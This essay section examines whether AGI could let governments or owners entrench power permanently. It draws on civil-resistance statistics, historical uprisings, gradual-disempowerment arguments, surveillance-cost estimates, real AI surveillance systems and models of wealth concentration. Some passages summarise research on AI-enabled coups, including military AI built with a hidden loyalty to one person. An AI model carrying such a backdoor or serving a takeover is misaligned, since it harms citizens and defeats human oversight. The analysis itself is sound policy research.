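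Chenoweth counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a national leadership or win territorial independence. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019, about 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s, but it has been below 34% since 2010. The rate for violent campaigns since 2010 is 8%.

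Newer figures confirm the decline, but estimates of its size vary. By 2022, Chenoweth was reporting the lowest success rates for nonviolent campaigns in more than a century. Chenoweth and Cebul count 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns from 1990 to 2020, or 46%, but that average includes the very successful 1990s. Psyche's *Most protests fail. What are activists doing right when they win?* puts the success rate of mass protests at two in three in the early 2000s and one in six by the early 2020s. In the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, Chenoweth's research group reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. A 10% success rate is so far below 34% that the two figures are presumably based on different movements or different definitions of success.

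The comparison with violent campaigns is also disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) re-examined the 2011 book that made the comparison famous, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. The paper found misreported results, conclusions that changed under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model, and no clear basis for claiming that peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. This criticism doesn't affect the evidence that peaceful campaigns now succeed less often than they used to.

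Part of the decline may have happened because governments learned, which would support the argument's third premise, that an institution learns from each challenge. Mass uprisings once took authoritarian governments by surprise. Now, Chenoweth writes, such governments infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence before they have built broad support. In 2020 Chenoweth still put more weight on changes in the movements. In the 1990s the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% since 2010, and recent campaigns have relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. The two explanations are hard to separate. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, a summary of a 2025 meeting of activists and scholars, reports that autocrats have learned to exploit the weaknesses of street protest and digital organising, while many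 movements struggle to adapt. Chenoweth writes that a standard set of authoritarian tactics spread during the 15 years before 2022. An AI layer might learn the same lessons much faster, though it would still need enough uprisings to learn from.

Even the lowest of these success rates would threaten a government over a long period. If a government faces one serious campaign each decade and has a one in ten chance of losing each time, its risk of falling is about 1% a year, and it has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years.

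### Chile, East Germany, Nepal and Tanzania

These averages don't show how quickly each side acted or whether the government's own people stayed loyal. The table compares four cases on both points.

| Country | How soon the government regained control | How long its opponents needed | Defection | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chile, 1972–73 | About four weeks, for the October 1972 strike | About ten more months | The armed forces and national police | The military seized power on 11 September 1973 |
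| East Germany, 1989 | Never | Five weeks, from the first Monday march in September to the mass march of 9 October | Security forces held their fire, and party leaders removed Erich Honecker | The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November |
| Nepal, 2025 | Never | Two days | The army did not act in time to save the prime minister | He resigned on 9 September |
| Tanzania, 2025 | About a week | They did not succeed | No visible split | The president began a new term on 3 November |

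Chile is the closest precedent for the argument about speed. Salvador Allende's socialist government brought in Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician who drew on Ashby's ideas, to help manage newly nationalised industries. Beer's project, Cybersyn, connected state enterprises to a control centre in Santiago by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telexes to find where supplies were short and which lorries and roads were available, and so kept essential goods moving.

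The network's faster information about lorries and factories helped the government survive the strike, but didn't settle it. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. He had recovered partly by relying more on the army, and the network did nothing to keep the generals loyal. The armed forces overthrew him ten months later.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, gave the government plenty of early warning. It had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informants in a country of 16 million. Protesters in Leipzig could also organise faster because people had been meeting for peace prayers at St Nicholas Church every Monday since 1982. When about 70,000 people marched through the city on 9 October 1989, the government had armed forces ready, but they didn't shoot, and the country's leader, Erich Honecker, lost power nine days later.

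Outsiders mattered as well. Hungary had opened its border in September, letting East Germans escape to the West. Germans and Hungarians tend to single out this decision when they explain the revolutions of 1989, while Poles and Catholics prefer to credit the Polish pope, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The Soviet Union also kept its troops in their barracks. If it had sent them in, as it did in 1953, the defection of East Germany's own forces might not have been enough to bring down the government.

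Soviet-style planning ended soon after the governments that enforced it fell. East Germany adopted the West German mark and a market economy on 1 July 1990, less than nine months after the Leipzig march. Russia freed most of its prices in January 1992, days after the Soviet Union dissolved. A planned economy depends on officials issuing orders and managers obeying them, so it can end almost as soon as they stop. Private ownership depends less directly on who is in office, although wars, taxes and revolutions have broken up many fortunes.

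The fall of Nepal's government in 2025 is some evidence against the fourth premise, that opponents need a long time to organise. The government blocked most of the large social media platforms on 4 September, when young people were already furious about politicians' children showing off luxury gifts online. On 8 September a peaceful mass march turned violent, and police killed at least 19 people. The next day a crowd burned down the parliament, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. Chenoweth and Cebul report that activists then used Discord, an online chat service, to choose an interim government.

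A prime minister lost office in two days, but replacing a political system usually takes longer. Chenoweth and Cebul think leaderless movements mobilise quickly and are hard to repress completely, but struggle to restrain violence or to make promises that the other side will believe. IGCC's *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* points out that broad coalitions also tend to agree only on what they oppose, which can allow the army or another disciplined group to take power. That happened in Madagascar, where the 2025 protests ended in a military coup. A new leader does not necessarily change the economy either. Chenoweth and Cebul cite research that found no link between youth participation in protests and later improvements in youth unemployment.

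Governments usually survive unrest. Mantoiu (2026), in *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026*, counts more than 70 countries with some form of unrest in 2025, and only a few of their governments fell. Tanzania's government survived by force. When protests broke out around the election of 29 October, the authorities cut off the internet, and the crackdown left more than a thousand people dead, according to Chenoweth and Cebul. President Samia Suluhu Hassan was sworn in for a new term five days after the vote.

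Willingness to kill can't be the whole explanation, because Hasina's government also killed hundreds of people the year before and still fell. The Bangladeshi army declined to enforce her final curfew, while Tanzania's security forces kept obeying orders. This fits Chenoweth's reading of the longer record, in which the success of nonviolent campaigns has depended much more on mass participation and on defections by security forces and economic elites than on foreign governments. Larger movements are more likely to cause such defections. Soldiers probably have thresholds too, since refusing an order to shoot is far safer when the rest of the unit also refuses.

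## Could a government stop needing the cooperation of its people?

East German security forces would not fire on the Leipzig marchers in 1989, and the Bangladeshi army would not enforce Sheikh Hasina's last curfew. Both governments needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of dependence explains much of why governments serve their citizens, and that it may matter even more than elections. A state needs people to work, pay taxes, fight and administer its laws, so it has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing. AGI in the strict sense could do all of these jobs, and as it took over each one, people could no longer hurt the government by refusing to do it.

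### Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials

A strike works if it withholds something the employer or the government cannot get elsewhere. According to Kulveit and colleagues, pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, so a strike by all American workers could still stop most of the economy. If AI did the same work at the same cost, the dockers in the imagined state could walk out and AI would still unload the ships.

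Workers might not lose this power as fast as they lost their jobs. Suppose AI does 95% of the work in the fuel industry, but a few hundred technicians still repair the pumps by hand. If they strike, the fuel stops, so each of them has more power than an ordinary worker had before. They lose that power only when robots can repair pumps too, so it matters that the strict definition of AGI includes physical tasks. But a few hundred people are much easier to bribe or threaten than a few million, and they may not want what everyone else wants.

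Refusing to pay tax hurts a government only if it needs the money. If households supply 80% of its revenue and a quarter of them refuse to pay, it loses 20% of its revenue. If AI companies come to supply nearly all the revenue and households only 8%, the same protest costs it only 2%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and rely less on taxing their citizens. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can spend the oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal.

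Oil states still need workers, though. Iran's government depended heavily on oil in 1978. A strike by oil workers that year cut production by more than half, and the Shah left the country the following January. A state funded by AI profits might not have this weakness, because AI could also run the wells, the power stations and the data centres.

The dependence could even reverse. If people lost their wages and lived on state payments, the government could punish a protest by stopping the payments. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that redistribution alone would solve the problem, since it protects incomes by making people rely more on a government that has less reason to listen to them.

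Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. It can't badly mistreat the groups it recruits from, or its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. Robots that obeyed the government would remove both restraints, along with a reason that governments once had to educate people and give them political rights, which was that they needed motivated soldiers. (Whether the robots would obey is a separate problem.)

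Officials can refuse less visibly. An official who thinks an order is wrong can lose a file, delay a permit or warn the family affected. If the government really controlled its AI officials, they would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Leaders who distrust their civil service would therefore have a reason to automate it even if doing so saved no money. Citizens might welcome the change at first, because services would be faster and petty corruption less common.

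A government can look after people it doesn't need, at least while elections work. Rich democracies pay pensions to tens of millions of people who no longer work and will never serve in the army, partly because pensioners vote. But these governments still need the pensioners' children, who work, pay taxes, serve in the army and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet shown what happens to elections when the government needs hardly anybody. Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a government would lose less by taking away civil liberties.

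### A deliberate seizure of power

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, the elected German government fled, and a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Trade unions called a general strike, senior officials ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp gave up after four days. He had enough soldiers to take the capital, but he couldn't govern without workers and officials.

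*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for people's cooperation. A head of state could replace officers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build military AI could give it a hidden loyalty that would have no visible effect until the armed forces relied on it. Or a small group that controlled the most capable AI could keep it from everyone else and use it to plan a takeover.

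The order in which AI takes over jobs matters. If Kapp had commanded robots instead of soldiers, the unions could still have stopped the trains and the bank could still have refused him money. AI that could fight but couldn't run a power station would make a coup easier to start, but the country would still be ungovernable afterwards. A plotter could try to hold on by force until AI could do the remaining jobs, but he would be vulnerable in the meantime. He would also have to trust the AI systems that took power for him, since he would have fewer people to check on them.

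A successful plotter would have a clear reason to make his position permanent, because he would have little public support and many enemies. He would also already control the AI systems that could watch those enemies. Such a leader might reach MacAskill's "escape velocity".

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their governments even if nobody tried to take it from them. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments makes better decisions than a rival that waits for human managers, so the rival has to follow or go out of business. A government that keeps human officers and regulators worries about falling behind one that doesn't. Each decision is reasonable for whoever makes it, but together they leave people with less and less to do.

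The losses then spread from one part of society to another. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, so companies mostly make what people want to buy. If wages disappear, people buy less and companies respond less to what they want. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money lobbying for rules that let them automate more and persuading the public that more automation is good. Citizens could try to stop this through the state, but by then the state may get most of its revenue from the same companies.

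In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today and still hold elections. Ministers sign laws that AI systems have drafted, and the laws are so complicated that only other AI systems can review them. In the worse outcome, people can't afford food or energy because AI systems make more profitable use of the land and electricity. Even a country that foresaw this might not avoid it, because refusing to automate could leave it poorer and weaker than countries that automated.

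Kulveit and colleagues also call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", which is harder to show than that it could happen, because something would have to stop people from winning their influence back. They suggest that an AI-powered state could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government. That could be enough, but somebody or something would have to keep doing it. If no person were in charge, laws and governments might go on changing for centuries, and the only thing locked in would be that people had no say in the changes.

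*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose their power. It's not obvious that both would happen together. Millions of people might lose their jobs while the remaining workers could still shut down ports and power stations, and voters could still elect a government that taxed or banned some uses of AI. If they did this early enough, they would slow AI progress before losing the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people might notice and coordinate, but expect the pressures in business, politics and culture to reinforce one another. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

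Estimates of this risk are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to human extinction, on top of other risks from AI. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. His figure doesn't cover the chance that people would survive but stay powerless.

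### Would a revolution still work?

Many people hope that if mass unemployment came, angry people would threaten the owners of AI, who would then agree to share their wealth, perhaps through a universal basic income. They base this hope on history, in which rulers often made concessions because they feared an uprising.

The opposing argument is that threats to strike or rebel would be empty after AGI. An employer could dismiss every striker and keep producing. A crowd willing to accept some deaths could once overwhelm a line of soldiers and take their weapons, but if it destroyed one armed drone, a hundred more could arrive. Voters might still win a basic income, but if a later government abolished elections, people could not defend that income by striking or rebelling, and the government would gain nothing by continuing to pay it. On this view, people have to secure their position while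 the government still needs them.

One objection is that revolutions were never won by numbers. The American, French and Bolshevik revolutionaries had, at best, about as many fighters as the governments they overthrew. They won because they were better coordinated and more united, and they struck while the other side was still preparing. If so, losing the advantage of numbers would matter less than the argument assumes.

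A defender of this view can reply that the number of soldiers who will fight matters more than the army's size on paper. About a thousand Parisians attacked the Bastille in 1789, and little more than a hundred men defended it. The king had thousands of other troops near Paris, but their commanders doubted that they would obey, and some of his soldiers joined the attack. If only 15,000 of a government's 200,000 soldiers will fight, it is weaker than a movement with 60,000 determined supporters. Successful revolutionaries often don't defeat the army, because much of it refuses to fight or changes sides.

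If AI forces obeyed orders, a government could use all the force it had on paper, however brave, popular or well coordinated the rebels were. Unlike human soldiers, robots would have no neighbours in the crowd to make them hesitate. This argument fits Chenoweth's finding that successful nonviolent campaigns have depended heavily on defections. It is less convincing about coordination, since rebels have often won by moving first and might still do so if they had AI of their own.

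Some revolutionaries have won without relying mainly on defection. The Chinese Communists spent years building their own army and administration in areas the government couldn't control, and then won a civil war. An AI-run state would have to find any such area early, or rebels might build their own factories and weapons there. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution has to prevent anyone else from building an institution of similar strength. That's easier for a world government than for a country whose enemies would shelter rebels across the border.

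The argument also treats "after AGI" as a single moment, although automation could happen in stages. If robots can patrol the streets but people still repair them, a strike by the repair crews could weaken the government more than a march by a million unemployed people. The government might anticipate this and automate repairs first. Even so, ordinary people could lose most of their power several years before a few groups lost theirs, and those groups could have a great deal more power in the meantime.

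### What it would cost to watch everybody

Replacing soldiers protects a government from defection, but the government would also want to find plots before they became dangerous. *AGI and Lock-in* puts the cost of an AI watcher at about $10 an hour, the 2022 price of renting eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together perform between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. At that price, watching all eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produced in 2022.

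A hundredfold fall in the price would cut the total cost to $7 trillion, or about $880 a person. That's still about 7% of the world's 2022 output, but a government that valued its survival above all else might pay it. At the historical rates in *AGI and Lock-in*, the price would take 8 to 26 years to fall that far. AGI could speed this up by improving chips, and could also make the world rich enough to pay more.

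But prices have barely moved since 2022. Nvidia's newer H100 does this kind of arithmetic a little over three times as fast as an A100, so about two and a half H100s would do the work of eight A100s. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* reports prices of about $2 to $12 an hour per H100, with a median near $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), since updated, lists Amazon's price as $5.97. A watcher would then cost about $5 an hour from a cheap supplier, $8.50 at the median and $15 from Amazon. Even at the slow end of the historical range, the price should have halved to $5 by now.

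The cause is a shortage of chips, not a lack of better ones. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that H100 rental prices had risen 40% as AI companies competed for capacity. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median rental price for the newest generation of chips went from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though some of that change may reflect a different selection of chips on offer. A government that wanted billions of AI watchers would make the shortage much worse. The world's chips in 2022 could have run at most a few million AI systems of this size, so the government would have to build factories before it could spend $700 trillion.

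But few governments would need to watch everybody all the time. A government could use cheap software to scan messages and movements, and have the expensive AI look only at what seemed suspicious. One minute of the AI's attention a day adds up to about six hours a year, which costs $61 a person at $10 an hour. Or the government could watch only one person in a thousand, choosing people such as army officers, union leaders and engineers.

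| Who the AI watches | Yearly cost at $10 an hour | Yearly cost at 10 cents an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight billion people, all the time | $700 trillion | $7 trillion |
| All eight billion people, one minute a day each | $490 billion | $4.9 billion |
| One person in a thousand, all the time | $700 billion | $7 billion |

A country of 80 million people could watch its most important 80,000 for $7 billion a year at the higher price, which is an ordinary budget for a large country's intelligence service. So the cost of computing probably wouldn't prevent effective surveillance, even though watching everyone would be extremely expensive today. The current obstacle is that nobody has yet built an AI system that can do everything a human watcher can, on any hardware.

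Choosing whom to watch is harder than paying for the surveillance. The person who starts an uprising may be a student with no record, and people's thresholds for joining a protest are hard to observe in advance. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution could restrict dangerous abilities instead of trying to identify dangerous people. It would mainly have to control access to military power and stop anyone from escaping into space to build a rival civilisation. It might also want to limit some ideas, but if its AI supporters were truly loyal, people could believe what they liked without threatening it. Such a government could leave most private life alone and still be almost impossible to overthrow.

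If a weaker government still relied on human engineers or soldiers, it would have to care what they believed, so it would need to watch far more of their lives. It would also have to watch other people's AI systems. An AI used for monitoring may not understand what a more capable AI is doing, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution might have to keep its own AI at the frontier, possibly by banning more capable systems.

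The table leaves out the cost of cameras and microphones, although phones already do part of that job. More importantly, it leaves out the cost of acting on what the AI finds. Suppose a system watches ten million people, a thousand of whom are plotting, and it judges nine people out of ten correctly. It will catch 900 plotters but also accuse about a million innocent people. The government then has to investigate everyone the system flags, imprison them all or ignore the warnings. Without robots, investigating or imprisoning that many people would take many loyal police and guards, and arresting a million innocent people could create the opposition the government was trying to prevent.

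### Evidence from AI systems in use today

The best-known statistical evidence that AI helps a government control unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments there bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 instances of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

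They also found that the purchases helped Chinese AI companies innovate. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology suppresses dissent and its use strengthens the industry that makes it. This gives some support to the idea that an institution learns from each challenge. A protest in one city could lead to better cameras, which would make it harder for the next protest to surprise the government.

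The results need some caution. The record of unrest comes from a database that relies on news reports, so if officials who bought cameras also censored the press more strictly, protests could disappear from the data without disappearing from the streets. And less unrest isn't the same as no unrest. In November 2022, after years of such purchases, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests didn't threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, but they show that people could still organise across a heavily monitored country and perhaps change a major policy. (The restrictions were also failing and expensive, so it's hard to know how much the protests mattered.)

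Facial recognition mostly makes human police more effective. It doesn't let a government do without them, so *AI-tocracy* is better evidence about early detection than about replacing the people who might refuse an order.

More recently, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) suggests that a government may not need very good AI. The researchers used procurement notices, audits, interviews and investigative reports to examine six systems, each in a different country, and compared them at ten stages, from original idea to current state. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern by type of government. Several features recurred in different combinations, including merged large databases, police access to records that other agencies had collected, and safeguards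 that users could ignore.

Moscow authorities introduced a facial-recognition system called Sfera so that metro passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Former protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun yet. This is a small-scale example, without AGI, of the early detection described in the argument about speed.

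The surveillance system in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained Uyghurs on a mass scale, collects biometric, medical, location and communications data. It collects some of this with advanced computer vision, but investigators found that the system used simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, to determine whom to detain. Accuracy matters much less to a government that is willing to imprison large numbers of innocent people. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can have authoritarian effects without highly capable models or AGI.

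Human refusal can also become a weaker check on a government before AI replaces anyone. The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, and says that its analysts check whether each target meets legal criteria. But investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite describe analysts spending only 20 seconds on a target and checking little more than whether the target was male. An analyst who does this could still refuse to approve a target, but has almost no chance of finding a reason to. A government might therefore keep employing thousands of officials and soldiers who restrain it much less than they used to.

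This comparison can't show how often such systems succeed. Sania and colleagues picked six systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, relied on public information about sometimes secret projects, and left for later work the features that might prevent abuse. In Amsterdam, developers testing a system to detect welfare fraud found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens, and city officials shut it down after a series of audits. Lavender may also be out of use, partly because of international pressure, though nobody has confirmed this. The other four systems, in the United States, Britain, China and Russia, are still expanding.

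## Could ownership and wealth become fixed?

People who own nothing can build wealth by saving from their wages to buy a house, or by persuading an investor to back a new company. A few of them end up richer than families that were already rich. According to one argument about AGI, these routes would close, and whoever owned the factories, data centres and land when machines replaced labour would go on owning them.

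### Why money would buy more after AGI

The argument starts from the observation that rich people today can easily buy machines and buildings but struggle to hire exceptional people, who are scarce, hard to recognise in advance and often too attached to their own projects to work on somebody else's. Talented people without much money can therefore still outcompete richer rivals. For example, by 1903 the scientist Samuel Langley had spent $50,000 from the US War Department on an aeroplane, which crashed into the Potomac River on 8 December. Nine days later, the Wright brothers flew one that they had paid for with the profits of their bicycle shop.

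AGI would change this because people could copy it. If one AI system were a brilliant engineer, anyone with enough computer chips could run a thousand copies of it. An investor could have AI systems start several hundred companies without having to find a founder. Politics might change least, since voters will probably keep wanting human representatives.

In his Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander describes how AI could freeze the distribution of wealth. Everyone would get about equally good investment advice from AI and so earn the same rate of return. The economy might grow enormously while each person's share of it stayed the same. Inequality could also jump just before the freeze, because stock in AI companies might rise far more than anything else.

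Large owners don't always win today, though. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had far more money and data than OpenAI, but OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot. If Google fell behind because it couldn't get the best work out of the right people, AGI might solve that problem. If it fell behind because big companies are slow and protect their existing products, small companies might keep beating them. But even a small company's founders would need enough money to run the AI.

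### What happens to a thousandfold gap

Suppose one person in a community of 100 has $10 million and the other 99 have $10,000 each. Everybody earns a 20% annual return on their wealth and reinvests all of it. After 30 years every fortune is about 237 times as large, so the richest person has about $2.4 billion and the others have about $2.4 million each. They are all rich by today's standards, but the richest person still has 1,000 times as much as each of the others.

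Now suppose the government takes 2% of everyone's wealth each year and pays the money out in equal shares. Then:

next year's wealth = 1.2 × (0.98 × this year's wealth + 0.02 × average wealth)

Average wealth still grows by 20% a year. The gap between each person's wealth and the average, measured as a multiple of the average, shrinks by 2% a year and so halves in about 34 years. The growth rate cancels out, so the halving would take as long in an economy growing by 2% or 200% a year.

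The table shows the ratio of the richest person's wealth to that of each of the others. In the last column there is no tax, but the richest person spends one percentage point of the 20% return and the others spend ten points.

| After | No tax | 2% tax, paid out equally | The same tax, repealed after 10 years | No tax, unequal spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 years | 1,000 | 99 | 290 | 10,600 |
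| 100 years | 1,000 | 15 | 290 | 2.6 million |
| 200 years | 1,000 | 2.6 | 290 | 6.8 billion |

The distribution of wealth would freeze completely only if everyone saved at the same rate, which is unlikely because rich people can live well on a tiny part of their income and save the rest. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect inequality to keep growing after full automation, in favour of the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors. The ranking of fortunes might then stay fixed while the gaps between them grew.

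Rich people may also earn higher returns. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell argues that the "privatisation of returns" is already concentrating wealth. If the most profitable companies don't sell shares to the public, ordinary savers can't buy them, even with a good AI adviser. In the example, if the average return stayed at 20% a year, a fortune that earned more than about 22.4% would grow faster than average wealth despite the tax.

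The tax also fails if people spend what they receive or sell their right to it. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses a basic income that people could not freely borrow against, to keep them from impoverishing themselves by spending decades of payments at once. The freeze therefore depends on political choices as well as returns, and a legislature could start or stop it.

### Would labour's share of income disappear?

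All of this assumes that people have almost no income except from what they own. Trammell and Patel think that was false in the past, which is why they believe the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to say that inequality naturally keeps growing. When rich people bought more tools, there were too few workers to use them, so the tools became less valuable and labour became more valuable. Robots that could use the tools would end this. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) identifies two claims that need separate scrutiny, one of which is that labour's share of income will fall to zero.

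In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, Stiefenhofer (2025) examines whether AGI can replace people under ten standard formulas for how labour and capital combine to produce output. In four of them it can if it is productive enough, in four it can't, and in two the answer depends on further assumptions. The best known, the Cobb-Douglas formula, gives each input a share of income set by a number called its elasticity. Stiefenhofer lets the elasticities of AGI labour and AGI capital rise over time while the human ones stay constant. With his numbers, human workers' share of income falls from 34% to 22%, and AGI's rises from 41% to 63%. But he chose the rising elasticities instead of estimating them, so the fall follows from what he assumed.

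A simpler calculation shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose human work and machine work each earn half of all income, and then the number of machines grows a thousandfold. The parameter ρ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and a value of 1 means it can do so perfectly.

| ρ | Human share of income afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 (the value in Stiefenhofer's simulations) | 0.2% |
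| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 99.9% |

With ρ at 0.9, people's pay would still rise by about 85%, because output grows so much. Workers could get richer even as their share of the economy shrank to almost nothing. AGI in the strict sense can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, which suggests a ρ close to 1. People might still pay extra for a human nurse or musician, so some human work could keep its value.

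Stiefenhofer recommends keeping ρ near zero, which he says would make people and machines strict complements, each useless without the other. In the standard formula, that happens only when ρ is a very large negative number. It is also unclear how a government could set ρ, since it mostly reflects what the machines can do. His model divides income between people and AGI, and AGI itself owns some of the capital, so the model can't show whether a few people or many would own the rest.

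### Alexander's reasons for doubt

Alexander gives eight reasons why wealth might not freeze, or why it might not matter if it did. One is that AI might kill everybody. Another is that AI might be benevolent enough to even out fortunes by itself, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. He isn't optimistic about this, because companies and governments will each prefer an AI that obeys them.

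Alexander thinks it pretty likely that governments will intervene. Voters who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs them may feel differently about immortal billionaires who do nothing. A high enough tax would push the return on wealth (Piketty's r) below the economy's growth rate (g), which Alexander expects to produce equality eventually. In the example above, the 2% tax lowers the return to 17.6% while the economy grows by 20%, so wealth does eventually equalize. But the richest person still has 15 times as much as the others after a century. The tax also depends on elections working for that long, when the government may not need its voters for anything else.

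Large families have broken up fortunes in the past. A tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter. But if everybody has four children, every fortune shrinks by the same proportion and the gaps remain. If the rich had four children per couple and everybody else had two, a thousandfold gap would take ten generations to close. Alexander imagines artificial wombs and robot nannies letting someone have thousands of children, but doubts this would matter much, since some rich people would still keep their fortunes whole.

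Poorer people could also save. Alexander supposes that investments grow a thousandfold in a year and that everybody receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later. A person who began with $1 billion then has $1 trillion, 40,000 times as much, and from then on both fortunes grow at the same rate. Anybody born a few centuries later would be hopelessly behind both. Saving would therefore replace part of today's inequality with a new inequality between generations, which could be just as permanent.

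His other three reasons are about why people might not mind. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars and the Earth about 3,000 billionaires, so the rich could move to planets of their own, or rule colonies and compete for settlers by offering them good lives. There might be nothing left worth buying except antiques and other prestige goods. Or people might live in virtual worlds where they could be as rich as they liked.

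Extreme growth makes poverty easy to end. If American billionaires own about $6 trillion and give away 1% of it, that gift would have to grow about 67,000-fold to provide $500,000 for every person on Earth, which would take 61 years at 20% a year. But even if these three reasons hold, ownership would stay fixed, and the poor would depend on the rich remaining willing to give. Settlers on a billionaire's planet would also need to be free to leave it.

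Alexander has since become more dismissive. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he treats capture by oligarchs as unlikely, a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance. He had earlier taken the danger seriously enough to suggest pushing AI companies back towards the structure OpenAI had around 2020, under which investors could make at most 100 times their money and the rest would go to a nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when its nonprofit received about 26% of the company instead.

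### How AI companies could absorb the economy

A government has to find wealth before it can tax it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which AGI could make wealth very hard to find. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning that it is improbable but would be catastrophic.

In Carvalho's scenario, the United States tries to stay ahead of China by exempting its leading AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, helping to finance them and limiting their competition. Cheap finance lets them buy power companies, chip makers and other businesses. The AI companies can also take the profits of firms they don't own. For example, an accounting firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its work around one supplier's AI can't easily go back, so the supplier can keep raising the price. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole".

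This only works if advanced AI stays expensive and hard to copy, and if the leading companies don't undercut one another. Carvalho thought this outcome had become less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025. If AI is cheap, he expects the profits to go to companies that sell applications of it, much as Google and Amazon made more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment. Wealth would be less concentrated, but those companies could still have a lot of political power.

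His argument about democratic and egalitarian institutions doesn't depend on the price of AI. Owners who no longer need workers have less reason to support public schools and pensions, and they might not need customers either. A family that owns a car factory today pays tax on profits, wages and purchases. If the factory makes robots instead, and the robots farm the family's land and build its houses, there are no transactions to tax. A wealth tax would still apply, but officials would have to value a factory whose products are never sold.

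Carvalho also shows that people can control much more than they own. Suppose someone buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion, has it buy 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and has each of those buy 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. That person now controls companies worth $300 billion with a stake of about $90 billion. Carvalho wants competition authorities to measure this kind of control. He also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, so that the rich have less influence over who gets a seat.

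The scenario assumes that rich people would mostly act together and feel little obligation to anyone else. Carvalho concedes that citizens might find allies in a rival or sympathetic faction of the elite. He expects democracy's decline to become irreversible as its institutions erode, but doesn't show what would stop a later faction from restoring them.

### Would today's owners keep what they own?

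Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the government arrested him in October 2003. His oil company, Yukos, soon lost its main production business, which ended up with the state company Rosneft. The workers kept producing oil through the change in ownership.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* makes a similar prediction about the owners of AI. In its scenario, machines do all the work and the state enforces property rights, so neither needs anything from shareholders. During a serious war, the state wants the shareholders' factories. The shareholders sue, but they have no army, so officials arrest them and change the names in the share register, and the next day the AI systems make missiles for their new owner.

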